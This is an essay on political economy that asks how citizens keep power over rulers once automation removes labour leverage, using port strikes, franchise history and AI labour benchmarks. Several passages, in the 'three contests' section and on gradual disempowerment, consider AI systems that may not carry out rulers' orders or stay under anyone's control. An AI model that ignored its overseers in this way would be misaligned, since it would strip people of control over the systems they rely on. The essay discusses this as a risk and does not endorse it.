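# Political Power Without Labour Leverage, and AI in the Courts

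## The question and the terms it uses

Labour leverage is the power people have because they can stop doing work that others depend on. Workers have used it to bargain over pay, and whole populations have used it, along with their ability to withhold taxes and obedience, to win concessions from their rulers. If machines did the work instead, rulers might no longer need the consent of the people they govern, but they might also lose power themselves. Economists and writers on AI have begun to study both possibilities.

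A dispute at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach shows this power in use. In November 2026 about 250 unarmed watchmen, who check credentials and patrol the terminals, came close to striking. They make up about 2 per cent of their union's workforce at the ports, but the terminals they guard handle roughly 85 per cent of Long Beach's cargo and 33 per cent of Los Angeles's. Thousands of longshoremen and clerks would probably have honoured their picket line. The two sides reached a tentative deal on the day the contract was due to expire (*Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Together the ports move more than 31 per cent of US containerised cargo, and their trade in 2025 was worth more than $1.6 trillion (*Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo*, Long Beach Post, 2026).

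Shortly before the deal, the employers were offering to raise a full-time watchman's average earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port workers could strike as union fails to extend contract* (2026). That pay is high for checking credentials, presumably in part because so much else stops when the watchmen stop working.

Now suppose machines drive the cranes and trucks, and cameras check the credentials. The watchmen can still walk out, but no longshoremen are left to honour the picket line, so unloading continues.

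Dockworkers know this, and some have used their leverage to protect it. In October 2024, a three-day strike on the US East and Gulf coasts cost the economy as much as $2 billion, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. The contract that followed rules out full automation and requires ports to hire new workers when they bring in new technology, Fortune (2025) reported. More than 45,000 dockworkers ratified the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, according to Parmar (2025). The union will then have to win the same protection again with the leverage it has at that time.

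Automation is closer in Australia, where the port operator DP World plans automated trucks at its four container terminals. The Maritime Union of Australia says the programme threatens up to a thousand jobs, about 60 per cent of the dockers. CICTAR, a pro-union research group working with the union, calculates that dockers' share of the company's Australian revenue has fallen from about half to about a third. The union cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028, so it has bought advertising and asked the government to change the law, as The Maritime Executive recounts in *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026).

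Dockers' power may matter to rulers because dockers strike over politics as well as pay. On 30 October 2026, strikers at 113 ports in 22 countries protested against the use of their ports for arms shipments, and also made demands about wages and safety. The walkout disrupted cargo operations at Piraeus and suspended ferries to the Greek islands, according to MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Continues Friday Against Arms Shipments*. The dockers had made a government policy harder to carry out.

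### Who holds power, and what kind

The *political elite*, or *rulers*, are the people who command the state, such as heads of government, senior officials, generals and party leaders. *Owners* are the people who hold the capital that produces most output, including AI systems and the computers they run on. The two groups overlap, for instance where a state owns the companies or a minister owns shares in them. The argument needs a separate term for each because they can also come into conflict.

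More precisely, the size of labour leverage is the loss a stoppage causes the other side after it has brought in the best substitute it can get. A substitute that is nearly as good and costs no more brings leverage close to zero, however skilled the work was. Leverage therefore differs from pay. If all 250 watchmen worked full time at the old average pay, they would earn over $42 million a year, which is tiny beside $1.6 trillion of trade. By contrast, a highly paid person whose absence nobody would notice for a year has little leverage.

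*Formal power*, which economists call de jure power, is power that the law gives, such as a vote or an office. *Actual power*, or de facto power, rests on money, force or organisation, whatever the law says. The Australian dockers could physically halt terminals tomorrow but have no legal right to do so before 2028, so for now their actual power exceeds their formal power. The worry about automation concerns people in the reverse position, who still have the vote but cannot make anyone honour the result. Automation leaves the law unchanged but removes one of the reasons the powerful have had for obeying it, and nobody knows whether the other reasons are enough.

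### Full automation and weaker assumptions

*Full automation* is the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that machines can do all economically important work more cheaply than people. It is a demanding assumption. "All" includes physical work as well as desk work. "More cheaply" matters because of a standard reply from economics, the principle of comparative advantage. It holds that even if machines are better at everything, people can still earn a living at whatever they are least bad at, because the machines have more valuable things to do.

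The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that this reply will always hold. He argues that people who expect to lose to AI may stop investing in skills, so human productivity falls while the machines improve. At some point, replacing people could be more efficient in physical terms, even in the tasks where they had kept a comparative advantage. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk but thinks it is becoming more likely.

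Much of the political argument holds even without full automation. Most people could still have jobs, perhaps with decent wages, but no labour leverage, because output would hardly fall if they all stayed at home. (Why anyone would keep paying for such jobs is a separate question.) This weaker assumption is important because people would lose their leverage without mass unemployment, the usual warning sign.

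Machines might also take over most of production while a few people remain essential to it. A port that no longer needs dockers, for example, still needs technicians. A strike by the technicians might do more damage than the dockers' strikes ever did, but they would be only a few hundred people out of the whole population, and they might bargain only for themselves.

The mildest version comes from *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that Carvalho takes as his starting point. They expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to create a future without work. Their term "so-so automation" describes machines that do a job about as well as the workers they displace, so people lose work while the economy gains little. On this view, labour leverage shrinks in some trades and survives in others. But their forecast rested partly on a judgement,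 made in 2023, that AI was not advancing fast enough to cause mass joblessness.

### How much paid work AI can do

One direct test of that judgement is the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 real projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork. An AI system gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the system passes if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. When the index began in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. According to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, the record was 15.8 per cent in July 2026, and Anthropic's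 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by 10 November. The next best model passed on 21.3 per cent.

This is very fast, but the index excludes physical labour, projects that need direct contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Freelance projects are also clearly specified from the start, unlike most of what an employee does in a week.

Epoch AI, a research group, tried to make its tests of models more like ordinary employment. It gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, had them find the relevant context themselves, and held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models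 in a later round, which included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. A model that earns two-thirds of the marks on a task may be much less than two-thirds as useful as an employee if a person still has to find and repair the missing third.

Employers may already be responding. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) used 34.8 million job postings by listed US companies to study the effects of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The study infers each company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moves with weekly agent use across the economy. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 2.11 per cent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 per cent over nine. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant fall for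 senior ones. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and fewer postings do not necessarily mean that workers lost their jobs. Still, the pattern is consistent with the broad base of workers becoming easier to do without before the people at the top do.

### What labour's share of income shows

The usual economy-wide measure is the labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Under full automation it would presumably fall towards zero. The preliminary estimate for the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026 was 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In late 1960 the share was 66.2 per cent (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

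On Phillips's chart, the share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so most of the fall came before AI could do much paid work and should not be attributed to it. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco says the recent gains in productivity also predate AI. So far, productivity growth remains close to its long-run average of 2.2 per cent, with output per hour rising 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter.

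The global trend is similar but milder. Between 2004 and 2024 workers' income grew by 53 per cent, about five percentage points less than productivity, according to International Labour Organization figures in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024). Lennon (2026) reported that the organisation expected global unemployment to hold steady at around 4.9 per cent in 2026. People are still at work, and still receive more than half of what American business produces. Neither employment nor labour's share of income measures leverage directly. As the watchmen's pay shows, workers with a small wage bill can have a great deal of leverage, and employment could be high in a country full of jobs that production did not need.

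### Three contests

Whether "the elite" will still need everyone else is three separate questions, and a ruler could do well on one and badly on another. Discussions of AI and power often merge these questions and treat the elite as one party.

Can rulers hold power over citizens who have no leverage? Carvalho thinks AI and robots would break a mutual dependence between capital and labour that has lasted throughout history. A country's output and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a universal basic income. This strong claim assumes that elites act on little besides material interest. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, have a related worry that AI widens inequality, which gives the rich more influence over policy, and that a weakened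 democracy then does less to reduce inequality. That cycle could occur while workers were still indispensable. The difference affects the remedy, because a generous transfer payment would narrow the income gap but give its recipients no leverage.

Can rulers hold power against the owners of AI? Carvalho describes how AI companies could, in effect, strike against a whole country by cutting off its access to critical applications. A handful of firms would then have the watchmen's kind of power. How much power they had would depend largely on competition, because a government that one company cuts off can turn to another if rivals can catch up cheaply. Carvalho also expects security concerns to draw the leading companies into partnership with the state, which leaves open whether the companies or the state would be in control.

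Can rulers hold power against the AI systems they rely on? A president whose tax office and army run on AI needs those systems to follow orders. Carvalho complains that a fixation on this technical problem has crowded out the political question of "who controls those who control the AI". That complaint is fair from the citizens' point of view, but for a ruler the technical problem is also political, because an order that the machines don't carry out is as ineffective as one that soldiers refuse.

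The three contests also affect one another. A government that replaces its clerks and soldiers with machines has fewer people who can refuse its orders, but the machines may belong to someone else and may not be fully under anyone's control. The change strengthens the government against its citizens and may weaken it against the machines and their owners.

### Why courts belong to the question

People who cannot withhold anything depend on their rights to a vote that somebody counts, to an income, and to keep what they own. Those rights depend on courts that will rule against powerful people, and on powerful people obeying the rulings. The Australian dockers are already in a mild version of this position, because so much of their case until 2028 depends on what the law allows. But AI can increasingly do the work of court staff, such as reading files, summarising arguments and drafting reasons,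 and some courts already use it. The technology that takes away people's leverage could therefore also do the work of the courts they would then have to rely on, and whoever controlled the AI systems in those courts could influence the rulings.

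## How work gives people a hold over their rulers

People can hurt a ruler who ignores them by stopping work, by withholding income from the tax collector, or by revolting. Strikes depend entirely on work, taxes depend on it heavily, and revolt depends on it less directly, so automation would not weaken all three equally.

An invented economy makes them easier to compare. It produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 as wages and owners 40 as profits. All figures below for this economy are illustrative.

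### Strikes

Suppose a strike stops 80 per cent of output for a year, and wages and profits fall in proportion. The owners lose 32 and the workers lose 48. The owners would be better off granting any raise that costs them less than 32 that year, which gives the workers bargaining power. But the workers lose more than the owners and usually have less saved, so the outcome depends largely on which side can hold out longer.

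Rulers have a stake in the dispute because their revenue comes from the same output. If the state taxes all income at 25 per cent, the strike cuts its revenue from 25 to 5. That gives the ruler a strong reason to end the strike, though not necessarily on the workers' terms, since sending in troops might also end it.

Strikers can also make demands of the ruler directly. Sweden's suffrage reform of 1909 followed demonstrations and a political strike (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*). Full parliamentary democracy came only after the labour protests of November 1918, which the Conservatives and the upper classes saw as a revolutionary threat.

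Beyond such cases, the evidence that strikes won people the vote is thin. A 2007 study by Kim linked strike activity to franchise reform in 12 Western European countries between 1880 and 1938. Aidt and Jensen (2014) report in *Workers of the World, Unite!* that the link does not hold after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that affected all of them at once. Strikes may still have mattered, but perhaps mainly when they seemed likely to lead to worse unrest.

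Automation threatens this channel more directly than any other, and the effects would extend beyond strikes. Von Knebel (2025) argues in *When We Are No Longer Needed* that unions made it harder to suppress workers, and that owners who needed educated staff had their own reasons to support public schools. Union protection and owners' reasons to support schools would both weaken as demand for labour fell. He also concedes that earlier technologies sometimes increased workers' bargaining power by making them more productive.

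### Taxes

A ruler who needs money can seize land or a mine, but wages exist only if somebody works. When taxes are heavy, people can work less, hide what they earn or leave. If the workers in the example moved a third of their wages off the books, the state's revenue would fall from 25 to 20. A ruler should therefore be willing to make any concession that persuades them to pay and costs less than 5 a year.

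The concession has often been a say over taxes and spending. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast explained the rise of the English Parliament in the seventeenth century partly as a means of committing the state to low taxes. According to *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2021), the Whigs who reformed the British franchise in 1832 began by increasing Parliament's control over public money.

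This kind of bargaining favours whoever pays. When Sweden's Conservatives conceded male suffrage for one chamber of parliament, they kept control of the other through rules that gave the vote to taxpayers and gave some people several votes. In the example, workers supply 15 of the state's 25 units of revenue. If wages disappeared and the state taxed profits instead, the owners would be the people it had to bargain with. (States that live on oil are the nearest existing case.)

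### Revolt

Workers who stay at work are certain to get 60. Suppose a successful revolt destroys 30 of the 100 units of output and gives the rebels the other 70, while a failed one leaves them with nothing. On average, revolt then leaves workers better off only if its chance of success exceeds 60/70, or about 86 per cent. Workers who earn a decent living have a lot to lose, which is presumably one reason revolutions are rare.

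A concession further raises the chance of success that workers need for a revolt to be worthwhile. If the owners hand over 5 units, the workers need a 93 per cent chance. If the owners hand over 10, the workers already have 70 and gain nothing by revolting, even if they are sure to win. Owners who expect a revolt to succeed should therefore be willing to hand over 10 units to keep the other 30.

Hardship lowers the chance of success that people need before revolt is worthwhile. If a bad harvest cut wages to 45 but left the spoils at 70, that chance would fall to 64 per cent. Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon found a pattern of this kind in sub-Saharan Africa. Their study covers 1990 to 2007, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Droughts led to riots, and these riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage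 points, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015). Aidt and Leon suggest that people with lower incomes have less to lose by contesting power, but also that drought drives people into crowded cities where tensions are already high. Under either explanation, people whose work has lost its value may still threaten a ruler.

The 86 per cent figure is calculated as if the workers were one person. But each person who joins a revolt hardly changes its outcome and takes on the full risk of being shot. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that the rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home. In practice, people need organisations that can bring out a crowd and keep it together. Factories and docks put thousands of people with the same grievances in one place, and unions give them leaders and money. Revolt therefore depends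 on work, even though the rebels are not withholding their labour.

### Why elites gave up the vote and not just money

If paying people 10 units would prevent a revolution, it is puzzling that nineteenth-century elites gave them the vote, which cost the elites far more in the long run. Acemoglu and Robinson, who later shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024), think the elites could not credibly promise future payments. People know that the elite will stop paying once the danger of revolution has passed. Giving them the vote changes who sets taxes in later years, when they can no longer revolt.

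The model treats rulers and owners as a single rich minority facing a poor majority. In most years a revolt would be hopeless, but occasionally, perhaps because of a war or a depression, the poor could win. The rich then choose between paying the poor for as long as the danger lasts and giving them the vote. If neither offer is good enough, the poor revolt. Taxes on the rich are limited because, above a certain rate, the rich move their capital into production that the state cannot tax.

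In the invented economy, suppose revolt is certain to succeed this year and would bring the workers 70 a year from now on. Transfers can take at most half of profits, or 20. Workers with the vote would take that 20 every year, while workers without it get 20 this year and again only in years when the threat of revolt returns. People value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so a steady 70 a year is worth 700 in total.

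| How often the threat returns | Transfers while the threat lasts | Revolt | The vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 20 | 629 | 700 | 800 |
| 1 year in 5 | 656 | 700 | 800 |
| 1 year in 2 | 710 | 700 | 800 |
| Every year | 800 | 700 | 800 |

If the threat returns in less than about 44 per cent of years, even the largest possible transfers are worth less than revolt. The elite then prefers to concede the vote, which leaves it with 20 a year instead of nothing. If the threat returns more often, transfers are enough to prevent revolt and the elite keeps its power.

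The table assumes that workers who take the money will never get the vote. If they expected the vote at the next threat, they might wait. With a threat every five years or so, 20 now and the vote next time would be worth about 749, so the elite could put off reform. With a threat only once in twenty years, the same offer would be worth about 682, and the elite would have to concede at once. Acemoglu and Robinson published a correction to the paper in 2018, but the broad argument about credibility does not depend on exactly where the thresholds lie.

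One surprising consequence is that people who can threaten the elite all the time are less likely to win the vote, because the elite has to keep redistributing to them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck while its parliament still could not appoint ministers. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote earlier. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments feared communism and redistributed land on a large scale around 1950, including half of South Korea's farmland. Neither country became a democracy until much later.

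By this logic, workers who expect to lose their leverage should use it to get something that lasts, because a pay rise can disappear when the leverage does. The American dockworkers' ban on full automation follows this reasoning, but it lasts only as long as their contract.

If the vote was a commitment to redistribute, redistribution should have followed it. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. The evidence from Western Europe as a whole is more mixed. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* covers the years 1820 to 1913 and finds that a wider franchise went with more public spending per head. Tax revenue per head first fell and then rose as the franchise widened, though this pattern may not be causal, and countries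 differed a good deal. Schooling is also weak evidence for the theory, since employers who needed literate workers might have wanted schools anyway.

### Revolutions abroad

Nobody can directly observe how frightened an elite was, so Aidt and Jensen looked at revolutions in other countries, from which both rulers and would-be rebels could learn something about their own chances. News travelled fast enough to make this plausible. English newspapers, for example, reported the Paris revolution of July 1830 within days.

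They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest for their main estimates. For 12 Western European countries, they tracked the percentage of men who could vote. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise in that percentage of almost two points in the short run and about 30 in the long run. They also studied the timing of reforms, in a sample they later widened to 21 countries. In the Western European countries, one more revolution raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75 per cent. When reform is rare, this is a small absolute increase. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year were 4 per cent, for example, it would rise to just under 7 per cent.

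Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen tried to rule this out by controlling for shocks common to all countries and for the number of prominent liberal authors each country had, and their result held. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the result away. Countries closer to a revolution also reacted more strongly, as one would expect if fear was the cause.

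But the effect was weaker in more unequal countries. Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, which includes repression, suggests why. In the invented economy, the vote costs owners 20 a year, worth 200 in total, so they would prefer a crackdown that cost less than 200. The more a poor majority could take from them, the more they would spend on repression. If automation moved most income from wages to profits, elites would have more to lose from democracy, and a threat that once won people the vote might lead to repression instead. The data cover only a narrow range of inequality, so extrapolating very far would be rash.

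War was also associated with a wider franchise in the main estimates, but not in the study of timing. When rulers need mass conscription, people may have another hold over them that does not depend on jobs.

### The Swing riots

The Swing riots in the English countryside offer closer evidence. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, landless farm labourers burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The riots were named after Captain Swing, the invented figure whose name was signed on the threatening letters. They fell mostly between two general elections. The second, held from April to June 1831, was effectively a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed.

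Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before. The average Whig share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but the increase they estimate, from 42.9 to 48.1 per cent, is nearer two-fifths of it.

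The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, which came before nearly all of the riots. This suggests that the riots did not simply break out where people already favoured reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw for themselves. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also predicted the number of riots from walking distance to Sevenoaks. This made the estimated effect larger, enough to explain the whole swing.

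This case is especially relevant because the rioters had very little labour leverage. They had no union, work was scarce, and farmers were replacing them with machines. A strike would have achieved little, yet the riots still frightened voters into supporting reform.

The rioters gained almost nothing. Soldiers put down the riots, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to people with enough property, raising the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. Farm labourers still could not vote. The elite had responded to a threat from the poor by making allies of the people just above them. Cox and colleagues also argue that the Whigs wanted to restrain the executive so that Parliament could safely give the state more power to repress. Large investments in policing followed almost immediately. An elite facing a population without labour leverage could likewise buy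 off a useful minority and police the rest.

The reform of 1832 had causes other than the riots. When the House of Commons first voted on the bill in March 1831, it passed by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that peaceful agitation, mass support for reform and political expedience all played an important part in that vote.

Histories of the Act often quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who told the Lords, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." Acemoglu and Robinson take this as an admission that he feared an uprising. But Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that they joined two statements from different occasions. He argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage. In context,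 Osborne's reading is at least as natural as theirs, so the riot data are much better evidence than the quotation.

### Movements led by industrial workers

The strongest evidence that work itself matters comes from comparing different kinds of protesters. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on anti-government mass movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006 and recorded which social group dominated each one. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any other kind, and more often than having no mass movement at all. This result was very robust, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant movements rarely brought democratic reform.

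*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019) explains that industrial workers can coordinate through unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties. It contrasts Tunisia's Arab Spring uprising, which included organised labour and led to democracy, with Egypt's, which drew mainly on middle-class professionals and did not lead to democracy.

Industrial workers may also succeed because they can shut down production, which students and most professionals cannot do to the same extent. The comparison does not separate this from their skill at organising. It also does not rule out that industrial workers tend to dominate protests in countries where democracy was already more likely, although the researchers accounted for a number of alternative explanations. The distinction matters a great deal for automation, because churches, neighbourhoods or online groups might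 take over organising from unions, but nothing obvious would replace the ability to stop production. Middle-class movements are often well organised but have a mixed record, which is weak evidence that the ability to stop production matters more.

### Competition within the elite

Some economists and political scientists think elites widened the vote mainly because of conflicts among themselves. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that when few people can vote, a party can win by handing favours to a small group of swing voters. When millions can vote, favours become too expensive, and parties have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Members of the elite who miss out on the favours may therefore prefer a larger electorate even though their own votes will count for less, and even if people without the vote pose no threat.

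The theory fits nineteenth-century Britain, where growing cities badly needed sanitation. Aidt and Jensen used urbanisation as a rough measure of demand for public services and mostly found no significant effect on the franchise. This is a weak test, because urbanisation also makes riots easier to organise.

The British reform of 1867 looks like the result of competition between parties. As Carlisle describes in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, the Conservatives under Lord Derby and Benjamin Disraeli passed a bill only a year after the Liberals had failed to pass theirs. Acemoglu and Robinson argue instead that Disraeli was limiting the damage from a reform that popular pressure had made inevitable. The Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. The Conservatives lost the next election, but the bill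 may still have seemed a sensible gamble at the time. Both accounts could well be right, with unrest forcing reform and party rivalry shaping the bill.

Women's suffrage is a clearer case. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical study of franchise extensions worldwide, concludes that elites gave the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but that women gained it mostly because parties competed for votes. By then the poorer classes had parties of their own, which saw women as potential supporters. So a group can win formal power without posing a revolutionary threat, at least where elections already matter.

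If labour leverage disappeared, this explanation would be the most hopeful, because rival politicians would still want votes and members of the elite might still want public services that they could not easily buy for themselves. It would be less reassuring if the richest owners had private versions of everything they needed, or if one faction had already defeated its rivals.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that democracy is brought about by people who have growing wealth but little political power. These people fear that the government will take what they own, so they demand a parliament that can stop it. On this view, inequality can help democracy when it reflects the rise of a new wealthy class outside the government. Automation might produce a similar conflict between the owners of AI and the political elite. The owners would then have reason to want limits on the state, including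 courts that protect property, but no particular reason to want everyone else to vote. Ordinary people would benefit only if the protections the owners won also covered them.

### Whether the vote outlasts the threat

Most people in democracies already have the vote, so for them the question is whether they can keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not address this, because it assumes that an elite never takes the vote back. They defend the assumption by arguing that people are relatively difficult to exclude again once they have voting rights and political parties.

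Some countries have reversed extensions of the vote, though. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Aidt and Jensen list other reversals, including those in Italy, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Germany between the world wars. In the invented economy, the owners would gain 20 a year by abolishing the vote, so a coup would be worthwhile if it cost them less than 200. The strikes, unpaid taxes and unrest that might follow have always been part of that cost.

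## What changes when production no longer needs workers

Automation would change how much an elite can lose from strikes, unpaid taxes and unrest. Suppose machines do nearly all the work in the invented economy. It still produces 100 units a year, but workers now receive 5 as wages and owners keep 95 as profits.

Before automation, a strike that stopped 80 per cent of output cost the owners 32. If a strike can now stop at most 5 per cent, and wages and profits again fall in proportion to output, the owners lose 4.75. In practice they might lose nothing, because if every worker walks out unpaid, output falls to 95 and the owners keep all of it.

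Workers also lose leverage as taxpayers. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, wages supply 1.25 of the state's 25 units of revenue, down from 15. If workers moved a third of their wages off the books, the state would lose about 0.4 units a year, compared with 5 before.

Automation weakens the strike but makes revolt more attractive. Workers who stay loyal are certain to get only 5, while a successful revolt still brings them 70. On average, revolt leaves them better off if its chance of success exceeds 5/70, or about 7 per cent, compared with 86 per cent before automation. The outcome therefore depends mainly on who controls force.

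Owners could buy off a revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that redistributes just enough to make revolution not worth trying. Revolution never happens, but the threat of it determines how much the elite redistributes. In the invented economy, this rule gives the following payments.

| Chance that a revolt would succeed | Yearly payment needed before automation | Yearly payment needed after automation |
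|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 2 |
| 25% | 0 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 |
| 100% | 10 | 65 |

Automation raises the return on repression even if it doesn't make repression easier. A revolt with an even chance of success was no threat to the owners before automation, but the same odds cost them 30 a year afterwards. They could save all of that by reducing the rebels' chances to 7 per cent, so they should be willing to spend up to 30 a year on police, cameras and armed drones.

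AI probably makes repression easier. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quell it.

The 7 per cent figure is also too low as a prediction of when people would rebel. Few people would accept a 93 per cent chance of ruin or death because the average payoff was good. The figure also assumes that rebels can use what they capture. Workers who seized a factory in 1900 knew how to run it, but machines that only their owners can control might be worth little to anyone else. If a successful revolt yielded 10 units instead of 70, it would need a 50 per cent chance of success.

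### The end of mutual dependence

Carvalho compares the automated economy unfavourably with feudalism. Feudal lords forced peasants to work, but they specialised in violence and could not grow their own food. An estate needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others, and custom obliged the lord to protect the people who worked for him. Even a brutal lord had a reason to keep them alive, which an owner with sufficiently capable robots would lack. Carvalho doubts that conscience would replace it, because he thinks moral commitment to other citizens depends on shared contact and identity. AI would let rich families live almost entirely apart from everyone else, and in his worst case the elite leaves the rest of the population to die.

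That case needs more than the end of mutual dependence. Having no material reason to help people doesn't give owners a reason to let them starve, and helping could become very cheap. If automation raised output from 100 units to 2,000, giving workers their old income of 60 would take 3 per cent of output, so a little goodwill or fear among the owners would be enough.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why even a small transfer might not happen. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in charge through votes or credible threats. Silicon Valley companies do their engineers' laundry because a competitor might otherwise hire them. States build schools and roads partly because educated people with good transport pay more tax. Once AI brings in the money, spending on people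 earns no return. Competition makes this worse, since a state that taxes its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind one that lets them reinvest.

The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. Drago and Laine suggest a way to tell whether something similar is happening with AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that figure rose towards the share of revenue that oil states get from oil, governments would be coming to depend on companies more than on people. The indicator is useful but rough, since governments can also raise corporate taxes for reasons unrelated to AI.

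*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone intending it, through a long series of decisions. Each decision is sensible on its own but leaves the state needing fewer citizens. A state automates its offices because AI costs less than clerks, and its army because a rival has automated. Rulers also have a political motive, since AI systems that work as intended do not take bribes or build power bases of their own.

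Citizens currently pay most of the state's taxes, staff its army and police, and write, interpret and enforce its laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state's dependence on them keeps governments responsive at least as much as elections do, though it is harder to notice because no modern state has been without it. A state funded by AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens were represented. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and even what the existing law was. Life under such a government could be pleasant for a long time, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

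They also point out that the obvious remedy, state support, gives the government a hold over people who used to support themselves and pay taxes. Suppose a basic income of 55 brings the workers in the example back up to 60, which would take a tax of about 58 per cent on profits. Revolt once again needs an 86 per cent chance of success. But more than nine-tenths of each person's income now comes from the government, and anyone who joins a protest could lose it, whereas wages came from many employers. A payment that the law guarantees to everyone would be much harder to use as a threat, provided that courts stopped the government from making exceptions.

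### Jobs without leverage

All of this assumes that production could do without people. The usual economic objection is that it never has. According to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, labour's share of income has been constant for more than 200 years, through repeated waves of automation. The record low in the American share makes this less reassuring. Rising pay would not show that the danger had passed, either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

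Leverage can also fall while pay rises. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages. If so, a technology that lowered the share would raise pay, at least in the competitive markets the calculation assumes. The paper warns that the lower share could still endanger democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

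In the invented economy, if output grew to 2,000 and workers still received 5 per cent, they would get 100, two-thirds more than before automation. A general strike would still stop only 5 per cent of output. Revolt would still be worthwhile on average with only a 7 per cent chance of success, but people who live well are presumably less willing to risk their lives. Workers could live comfortably with very little power, and might not notice how little they had until they disagreed with the government about something important.

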